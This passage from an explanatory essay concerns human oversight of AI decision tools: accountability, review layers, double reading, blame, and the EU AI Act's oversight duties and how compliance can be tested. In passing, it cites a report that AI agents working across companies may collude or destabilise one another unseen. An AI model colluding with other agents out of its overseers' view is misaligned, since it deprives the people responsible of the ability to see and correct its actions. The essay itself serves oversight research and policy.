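Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator, but this did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Accountability may work only when people feel accountable, or careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

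Telling people that they are responsible for a decision seems to do little. In *Check the box!*, participants used an AI system to select job applicants, and the researchers reminded some of them that the decision was their responsibility. In the first task, these participants clicked on one level of detailed information 32 times on average, compared with 28 in the control group, but spent 207 seconds there, compared with 234. With about 30 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Stating in a job description that the overseer is "responsible for the final decision" will probably not make her check more.

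### Explaining only the overrides

Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a report only when an overseer overrules the system discourages overrides. They do not test this, but signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be. Many organisations could be tempted to adopt such a rule because overrides are rare and seem exceptional.

Take the earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and an overseer with a d′ of 2. If she considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion is zero, and she catches about 17 errors. Now suppose that every override requires a report, which she minds five times as much as a false alarm. Overriding pays only if the odds that the output is wrong are at least

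(1 + 5) / (49 − 5) = 0.14

Odds of 1/49, or 0.02, were enough without the report. With the report, her criterion rises to 0.95, and she catches only about ten errors. If she also had to write the same report after accepting an output, both choices would involve the same extra work and her criterion would stay at zero.

The report also reduces her false alarms, from about 155 to 25. This could help where people override too freely, as most of the bail judges did in Angelova and colleagues' study. A court might reasonably ask such judges to explain their overrides. But when an overseer's main task is to catch rare and serious errors, the same rule discourages the overrides she is there to make.

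### Which decisions to examine

An employer could avoid this bias by asking the overseer to explain a random sample of all her decisions, chosen after she has made them. She would then have to be ready to defend accepting the AI's output as well as overriding it.

The evidence for requiring people to justify a random sample of their decisions is weaker than the argument for it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. This did not make them more accurate or change how they reached their judgements, and it made them less confident on those trials. The researchers question how effective their form of accountability was. Still, requiring justification for a random sample may remove the penalty on overriding without making anyone more careful.

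How well an overseer decides can also depend on who she has to explain her decisions to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often work harder but may decide less well when they try to anticipate what somebody else wants. If an overseer has to explain herself to the manager who bought the AI system, she may assume that agreeing with it is safest. She has less reason to assume this if her reviewer has no stake in the system and doesn't reveal a preferred answer beforehand.

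Together, the results support holding overseers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, whether they accept or override the AI's output. They give little support to general reminders of responsibility. The argument against requiring reports only for overrides is based on reasoning about incentives, so an employer with this rule should compare how many errors its overseers catch with and without it.

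Accountability also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy worked more slowly. Suppose an overseer checks 420 cases in a seven-hour day, at one minute each, and then also has to explain 5 percent of her decisions in notes that take four minutes each. Her employer would have to lower the quota to 350 to keep her checks at one minute. If the quota stays at 420, the notes will take 84 minutes and leave her 48 seconds per check.

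## Teams, layers of review and feedback within an organisation

An employer that reviews a sample of its overseers' decisions adds a second layer of oversight. Most organisations need more than one layer, because a person who judges one output at a time sees too few cases to notice a gradual change in the system and often lacks the authority to fix it. But each extra layer also gives people someone else to rely on or blame.

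### The task and the three layers around it

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own goals, staff and procedures, and often its own software. They divide this second layer into real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of performance over many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties.

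Overseers in all three follow the same loop. They monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to act and intervene if necessary, then monitor the effect. For the CT tool, the loops look roughly like this:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators |
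| Monitor | The tool's flags, compared with the images | Clusters of overrides, alert rates, incident reports | Audits, reports of harm, negligence claims |
| Assess | Could this output harm this patient? | Is the problem repeated or widespread? | Does the hospital's use breach the tool's approval? |
| Decide | By her own judgement | Through a safety board with set procedures | Through formal legal procedures |
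| Intervene | Correct the report, ask for a second opinion | Retrain, restrict or suspend the tool | Order changes, withdraw approval |

The boundaries between the layers are not always clear. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their CT example it relies on periodic audits and reports of serious incidents. A hospital can avoid confusion by naming a person and a review date for each oversight task, whatever it calls the layer.

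### A pattern that no single radiologist can see

Suppose the tool raises false alarms on 1 percent of scans, as the best tool in Stockholm did, and a software update increases this to 4 percent on one scanner. Twelve radiologists each read 25 scans a month from that scanner. In the first month after the update, about a third of them see no false alarms from it. A radiologist who sees one has little reason to worry, because she saw at least one in more than a fifth of the months before.

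Across the department, however, that scanner's false alarms rise from about three a month to about 12. At the old rate, chance alone would produce 12 or more in only one month in 16,000. A safety officer who adds up the overrides would therefore notice a fault that none of the 12 radiologists could recognise from her own cases.

The officer could find it sooner by checking every week. She would then expect three false alarms a week, compared with fewer than one at the old rate. But even at the old rate, three or more would occur by chance in about one week in 25, so she would start about two needless investigations a year for each scanner. Gaube and colleagues suggest weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents and software updates.

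Some patterns are spread too thinly for any single organisation to detect. If a fault appears once a year in each of 100 hospitals, they can see the pattern only by pooling their reports. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that work across company boundaries. The agents may collude or destabilise one another in ways that no participating company can observe on its own.

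### What connects the layers

The safety officer needs a log of overrides that records which scanner produced each image. Without that information, she can count only the department's total false alarms. With 3,000 scans a month, that total would rise from about 30 to 39, which could easily be chance. The log should also record the software version and the radiologist's reason for disagreeing.

The hospital needs feedback on outcomes to learn about errors that nobody overrode. For example, a later scan may show a missed bleed. The Stockholm hospital already got some of this feedback from its second reading of every scan. These results should go to the safety officer, who can look for patterns, and to the radiologist who missed the bleed.

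People affected by a system can also give feedback. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the seminar that produced the framework, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise work by Motahhare Eslami on users who investigated algorithms themselves and found harms that formal audits had often missed. A rejected job applicant may be the first to notice that the software misheard her, but her complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can examine the system.

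Escalation routes take overseers' reports of problems to people with more authority. In the framework's air traffic example, controllers report incidents to supervisors, who inform the design, safety and legal teams. The organisation also logs errors that caused no incident. Changes then reach the controllers, often after the new software has run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. A radiologist who reports a fault also needs to hear what was done about it, or she may stop reporting faults.

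Finally, someone must be able to suspend the system before the investigation is over. Gaube and colleagues give this power to the systemic layer, but they also warn of "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault as normal. A limit set in advance would make this harder. For instance, the hospital could decide to switch the tool off for any scanner with ten false alarms in a month until the supplier has explained them.

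### Two overseers who wait for each other

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template in which an organisation records who does what in each layer. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

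Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the task to the other. The researchers do not say which two, but the completed form suggests how this could happen. It lets both the technician and the compliance officers stop the system at their discretion. If scores for non-native speakers fell, the technician might send a warning and wait for the compliance officers to act, while they waited for her to confirm a technical fault. The employer could require the technician to stop the system once transcription errors for any group pass an agreed rate, and let the compliance officers decide when it may restart.

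Members of the research team completed the forms themselves. The exercise shows that the template can expose a gap in a plan, but the team did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates diffusion of responsibility with two factories that pollute a river, where the fish die only because both do. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. The same holds for two overseers who could each have stopped a harmful system. The paper describes such diffusion as generally undesirable. But an employer that removes it by letting only one person stop the system also loses its backup, so it is safer to let both overseers stop it and specify who must act first.

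### Errors that two reviewers share

A backup is useful only if the second person catches errors that the first one misses. If an organisation acts whenever either reviewer flags an output, then

share caught = 1 − (share the first misses) × (share of those the second also misses)

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 40 percent of what the first missed, and together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing, and together they still catch 60 percent.

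A second reviewer also adds false alarms. In the table's hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each reviewer flags 5 percent of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs flagged, of 980 |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| One reviewer | 12 | 49 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can flag | 16.8 | 95.6 |
| Two reviewers who make identical judgements | 12 | 49 |
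| Two independent reviewers, both must flag | 7.2 | 2.5 |

Breast cancer screening suggests where real reviewers fall between these extremes. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings, each read by two radiologists who did not know each other's opinion. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second another 82. A further 168 were found in other ways, nearly all between screenings.

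The first reader found 71 percent of the 866 cancers. The two readers together found 81 percent, less than the 92 percent they would have reached if the second had also found 71 percent of the cancers the first missed. Some of the cancers both missed may have been invisible at the time of screening, in which case more readers would not have helped. The second reader also added 530 false alarms, or between six and seven for every extra cancer found, while the first raised fewer than four for every cancer found. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

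### When the second reviewer sees the first one's answer

Two reviewers make more of the same errors if one can see the other's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they could not. English centres send disagreements to arbitration, so a case can skip that step if the second reader agrees too easily.

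Hiding the first opinion did not clearly change how many cancers the English centres found, perhaps because arbitration corrected some mistakes. The centres that hid it may also have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without arbitration, where screening detected 83 percent of cancers when the first opinion was hidden and 76 percent when it was visible. However, hiding it also led to more biopsies of harmless growths.

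People may also make less effort when they know that someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested for this by having people search 320 noisy images for a rare letter. People working alone found 39.8 percent of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 70.9 percent, somewhat more than the 64 percent expected if two people searched independently, each with the solo success rate. Neither member of these pairs searched less thoroughly than people working alone.

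In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that the researchers had scripted to be highly reliable. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, although the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. A radiologist who sees a good tool's flags before reading a scan has a similar reason to search less.

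Pairs who monitor a machine at the same time have done no better than individuals in several studies. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person did. An employer that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have reviewers work separately, hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, and send disagreements to a third person. It could also give the reviewers different information. When they check medical scans, for example, one could also see the patient's symptoms, since two people who look only at the same faint image are likely to miss the same bleed.

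### Designing for distrust

Hiding one reviewer's answer from the next is a small act of distrust. Johann Laux, one of the framework's co-authors, argues that organisations should build distrust into oversight more generally, because overseers may lack the skill to do the job or have reasons to do it badly. The argument draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who don't deserve trust. Laux derives six principles from this:

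- Justification: the organisation produces evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them.
- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that they have less reason to please a client in the hope of repeat work.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which limits the damage from one person's bad motives.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body has unchecked power.
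- Justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision can challenge it, and overseers answer for their failures.
- Transparency: the organisation discloses how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform.

Rotating auditors can conflict with retaining expertise, because an auditor who leaves after two years takes away knowledge of the system that a successor has to rebuild. Groups can also amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them out. Laux considers two people too few for pooling judgements, since they have no majority when they disagree. Three people who are each right 80 percent of the time would reach the right majority verdict in about 90 percent of cases if their errors were independent, but in only 80 percent if they all made the same mistakes.

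Laux expects the principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against a lack of skill. The proposal is theoretical and mainly concerns public bodies. The screening studies give some support to independent judgement, but they do not test rotation or appeals. Organisations also have to put distrust into practice as well as into written rules. Uber, for example, recorded its test drivers on video but rarely watched the recordings.

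### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

When several layers fail at once, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator, however, protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear power plant supervised by a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After a fault shut down the reactor, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off pumps that the safety system had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

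The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The operators' mistakes did make it worse, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that misleadingly stayed full. The commission also called for controls designed around the people who use them.

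The layers above the operators had also failed. Plant managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started, and had kept the reactor running. Two days before the accident, a worker had left valves closed after a test, and it later emerged that workers had been told to save time and money on such tests. An official at the regulator judged that valve maintenance at nuclear plants was under-regulated. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

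Feedback can also arrive too late. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish notes that American news reports focused on the pilots, and that a typical one didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already known about the problem.

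Elish discusses a few famous accidents, which cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. Sometimes operators aren't blamed at all. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer, because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Some operators do deserve part of the blame. The operator in the Tempe crash would have had time to react if she had been paying attention, so she shares responsibility with the company that relied on her attention.

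Unfair blame could also discourage people from reporting problems to other layers of review. A radiologist who expects her managers to blame her for every missed bleed has a reason not to report one, and the safety officer then lacks the information she needs to find a faulty scanner. With AI agents, investigators may instead be unable to hold anyone responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes cases in which they can identify the agent at fault but cannot trace it to a person or organisation, for example because several users shared the same login.

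### Oversight for show

An organisation can also use a powerless overseer to make a system look safe before anything has gone wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) modelled the title of *Humanwashing* on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. They also want researchers to observe overseers at work and count how often they override the AI.

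The paper is a polemic and does not measure how common humanwashing is. Part of its argument relies on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which measured how well people and AI perform together, not whether anyone used the person's involvement to mislead the public. Its two questions are still useful, and they apply equally to an organisation with three layers of oversight, because a chart of committees is no better evidence of supervision than a signature. A hospital could answer them by publishing how many errors each layer caught and how long the tool stayed in use after the first report of a serious fault.

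## What the law requires and how compliance can be tested

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education, public administration and medicine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

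### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CT tool, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build measures into the product, such as an off switch, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans. Both kinds of measure must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

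Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26(2) adds duties for the deployer. The last column of the table shows which of the four conditions for effective oversight each rule supports, according to Sterz and colleagues.

| Rule | Who must act | What the overseer needs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Provider | To understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
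| 14(4)(b) | Provider | To remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| 14(4)(c) | Provider | To interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | Provider | To decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | To intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Causal power, self-control |
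| 26(2) | Deployer | Competence, training, authority and support | Epistemic access, causal power |

This division affects who is responsible when oversight fails. If the CT tool's software gives the radiologist no way to correct a report, the supplier may be in breach of Article 14. If the software allows corrections but her manager forbids her to use the override, as some managers did in the Polish job centres, the hospital has denied her the authority that Article 26 requires. Article 26 also obliges deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

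Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer agrees with it more often, as in English breast cancer screening. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second reviewer for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

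### Missing motives and a single named bias

The table has no entry for fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the Act regulates actions rather than motives, although its heavy fines give companies a reason to comply. A fine for the bank does little to change the motives of a loan officer who earns a bonus for each closed file. The bank could train her, give her a well-designed screen and the authority to override, and still pay her in a way that rewards skipping the checks. Neither article mentions pay or workload, so a court would have to decide whether the words "support" or "effectively" cover them.

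By contrast, Article 14 names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the opposite error. A cautious provider could therefore design a system that encourages overseers to doubt it too much, and the wrong overrides would harm the deployer and the people the system is used to judge.

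The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and chooses and trains the staff. Article 26 does not explicitly require deployers to address automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should, since an overseer who doesn't know about the bias arguably lacks the necessary competence.

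Sterz and colleagues also criticize the list more broadly, calling it a loose collection of items. Its items range from a specific stop button to a vague duty to understand the system's limits. The list covers the system's output but not its input, although the call workers at the child-abuse hotline could correct wrong risk scores partly because they could look up the correct input data.

A provider can also avoid these duties if its own assessment finds that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses poses no significant risk. One ground for this exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system can sway people even if its maker intended it only as support. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a partial safeguard in the European Commission's draft guidelines,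 under which adding a person who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and now in force, changed the timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties for standalone systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, which probably include the CT tool, start on 2 August 2028.

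The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy; now they must take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" training.

### A person in the process or an effective overseer

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has consented to.

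Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person could oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux point out that a clerk who clicks "approve" without looking might satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14. A system that acts unless a well-prepared supervisor intervenes could protect people better than one that waits for such a clerk's approval.

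The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender's later decision depends decisively on it, even where an employee of the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could follow Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. As a cautious approach, the EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design the oversight accordingly.

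Rules outside the EU often focus on whether a person is involved. The original 2019 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, sorted systems into four levels of impact and required a person to make the final decision at the top two. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement, though Langer and colleagues describe these countries' rules as less specific than the AI Act's. In the United States, the state laws at issue in the Cigna case require a company doctor to review certain insurance denials. A doctor's signature is easy to verify, but at 1.2 seconds per denial, it may be little evidence that the doctor reviewed the case.

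### Green's objection

The most influential criticism of these laws is that they demand something people often cannot do. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they take for granted that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In Green's view, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the functions these policies assign them.

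The first problem leads to a second, because the rule can help an agency adopt a faulty algorithm without fixing it. The agency can answer doubts by pointing to the official who checks the algorithm. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. On this view, a useless oversight rule does more harm than no rule, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

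The published version of the paper, Green (2022), proposes that institutions take over the main burden in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval. For a bail algorithm like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, the first stage might have revealed that most judges' overrides made the results worse.

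Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, raised a similar concern while the AI Act was still a draft, and wanted Article 14 to acknowledge that people often misjudge an algorithm's recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article proposes that the Act require randomised trials of oversight, and that nobody use a system in its current form if people cannot prevent its biases.

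AI agents make the assumption even harder to defend. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes concerns that human oversight may be fundamentally incompatible with systems designed to act independently. The Commission can consider autonomy when it assesses a system's risk, so the systems that are hardest to supervise could face the strictest oversight requirements. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose setting limits before the agent acts. This could meet part of those requirements, but someone would still have to show that the agent stays within the limits.

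### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they warn against abandoning oversight because of it. In some studies people did catch the machine's errors, as the hotline workers did. They argue that both supporters and critics first need a clear account of what effective oversight is, and offer their four conditions as one. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects oversight altogether, but a weaker one to Green, who would allow oversight wherever an agency can show that it works. The agency can use the four conditions to decide what to look for, but it still has to collect the evidence.

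Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the Act's duty on automation bias as a duty to print a warning in the manual. In their view this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make it more effective. If courts agree, providers would need something close to the evidence that Green wants. No court has yet applied the high-risk rules, so this reading is untested.

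The EDPS shares Green's worry about legitimacy and says that organisations should not use human oversight to justify deploying a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Watson's suppliers had assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. The EDPS still treats human oversight as one of several safeguards and recommends ways to strengthen it, including outside audits and, following Laux, institutionalised distrust.

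Even after these replies, Green's proposal and the AI Act differ on what should happen when nobody knows whether oversight works. Green's proposal would bar a government agency from using the system, while the Act lets most providers in the listed fields assess their own compliance and then sell the system. The protection the Act gives will therefore depend largely on what counts as a convincing test.

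### Checklists and records

The easiest test to run is a checklist. Langer and colleagues give examples that an auditor could take almost directly from Article 14: somebody has told the overseer about automation bias, she has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button. An auditor can check these in an afternoon, but the answers don't show whether she would notice a bleed the system missed. The list could also grow without end, for instance to cover the skills she needs or the longest shift she may work.

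Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed version in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of guiding questions for providers of hiring systems. They found that a provider that builds its product on another company's language model may be unable to get the technical information needed to answer the questions, which leaves the employer that buys the product with less to base its oversight on. The researchers have not yet evaluated the checklist empirically.

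Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. Records of what overseers did are better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Such records are more useful for proving that oversight failed than that it worked. A doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds cannot have read the file, but one who signs after five minutes may not have read it either.

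### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Auditors may also count how often overseers disagree with the system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. As in Durham, frequent agreement alone does not show how carefully the officers checked the recommendations.

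Suppose four organisations each review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and override 50 of them, the same rate as the Spanish police. Each override either corrects a wrong output or turns a correct one into an error.

| Organisation | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs reversed | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| A: careful overseers | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
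| B: overseers who override at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| C: a poor system and overseers who flag only obvious errors | 200 | 48 | 2 | 154 |
| D: an excellent system and suspicious overseers | 10 | 9 | 41 | 42 |

Oversight removes four fifths of the errors in organisation A, but nearly doubles the number of errors in B and quadruples it in D. In C, three quarters of the errors go uncorrected, but almost every override is right, so an auditor who examined only the overrides would be impressed.

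A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If the supplier improved organisation A's system until it made only ten errors in 1,000 outputs, perfect overseers would override 1 percent of outputs. To meet a target of 5 percent, they would have to reverse 40 correct ones. People might respond to such a target as many participants did in Holstein and colleagues' study, where they collected a bonus for "their own" answers by re-entering the AI's.

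The rate becomes informative once an auditor knows how often the system is wrong. Overseers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / error rate

In organisation C, the limit is 5 / 20, or 25 percent. If VioGén misjudged 10 percent of cases, the officers could have corrected at most half of those errors. The limit can prove that oversight is inadequate, but a high limit doesn't prove that it is good, as organisation B shows.

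Auditors can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of all outputs. The EDPS recommends checking more outputs where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using samples that represent different groups of people. It also warns that these reviews usually happen after the decision has taken effect. An audit does not help a family that was wrongly refused benefits if its case is not in the sample.

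### Testing real overseers

An auditor who plants errors knows which outputs are wrong, so doesn't have to work out the right answers. The test must also include correct outputs, or overseers could pass by rejecting everything. Langer and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set time detect problems, intervene when necessary and override bad outputs correctly. An organisation could also use such a test to compare two screens or two training courses.

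Such a test needs more errors than one might expect. Suppose a regulator requires overseers to catch 80 percent of errors and sets a test with 20 errors and a pass mark of 16. A team that catches 70 percent of errors on average would still pass about 24 percent of the time. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 80, the same team would pass only about 2 percent of the time.

The best tool in Stockholm would make 100 errors in about 7,000 scans, which would take more than 230 hours to review at two minutes each. Planting errors in one scan in five would cut this to 500 scans and about 17 hours, but the team would probably catch a larger share of errors than usual because they would be so common. A hospital could instead plant one error in every 50 scans during ordinary work, reaching 100 errors after 5,000 scans. This would take longer but would test people under their normal working conditions.

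A pass mark also doesn't show whether the overseers improve on the system. A randomised trial could test this by assigning recorded cases with known answers either to the AI alone or to the AI with an overseer, then comparing the harm from the remaining errors. Organisation D would fail this comparison even though its overseers catch 90 percent of errors.

Langer and colleagues also point out that trials need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. They add that it is unclear how often to repeat a trial when the software or the staff change, and that small companies may be unable to afford any of this. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. However, a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An overseer who looks attentive and has a stop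 button and a certificate would pass, even if they miss most errors. It would be safer to decide based on the possible harm, and to require trials for systems such as the CT tool whatever the checklist shows.

### When the right answer is in dispute

Even a well-designed trial needs agreement on which outputs are wrong, and people may not agree on which outputs are unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the system misses the provider's target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably decide that the process was fair.

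The provider's target doesn't bind the overseer. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, so she has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If an auditor tests her decisions against the provider's figure, a decision that a court would consider good judgement under the law could be counted as a failure of oversight.

Automation bias is just as hard to prove in a single case. An overseer who accepted a wrong output may have relied on it too much, or may have examined the evidence and made an honest mistake. Psychologists usually establish a bias by studying many decisions in an experiment, and re-creating a workplace for a lawsuit would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of the work, such as the instructions, the screen and the logs.

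### The state of European standards

Technical standards should eventually settle some of these questions. A provider that follows an official European standard under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. Langer and colleagues mention two relevant projects that were still in development when they wrote: a Trustworthiness Framework by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, it gave the late arrival of standards as a reason.

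Some uncertainty will remain even after a standard is finished, because courts can reject the presumption. Judges have to decide whether the oversight was effective in the particular case. Sterz and colleagues warn that a standard could fail in court if its drafters have no clear idea of what "effective" means, and they offer their four conditions as a guide.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. This research would include work on algorithm aversion and other biases as well as automation bias. A supplier that relied on explanations to keep radiologists alert would then have to reconsider once experiments showed that explanations often fail to do so. Courts would also have to deal with scientific disputes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect judges to look closely at who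 did the research, and to give more weight to studies by public institutions than to those by companies with an interest in the result.
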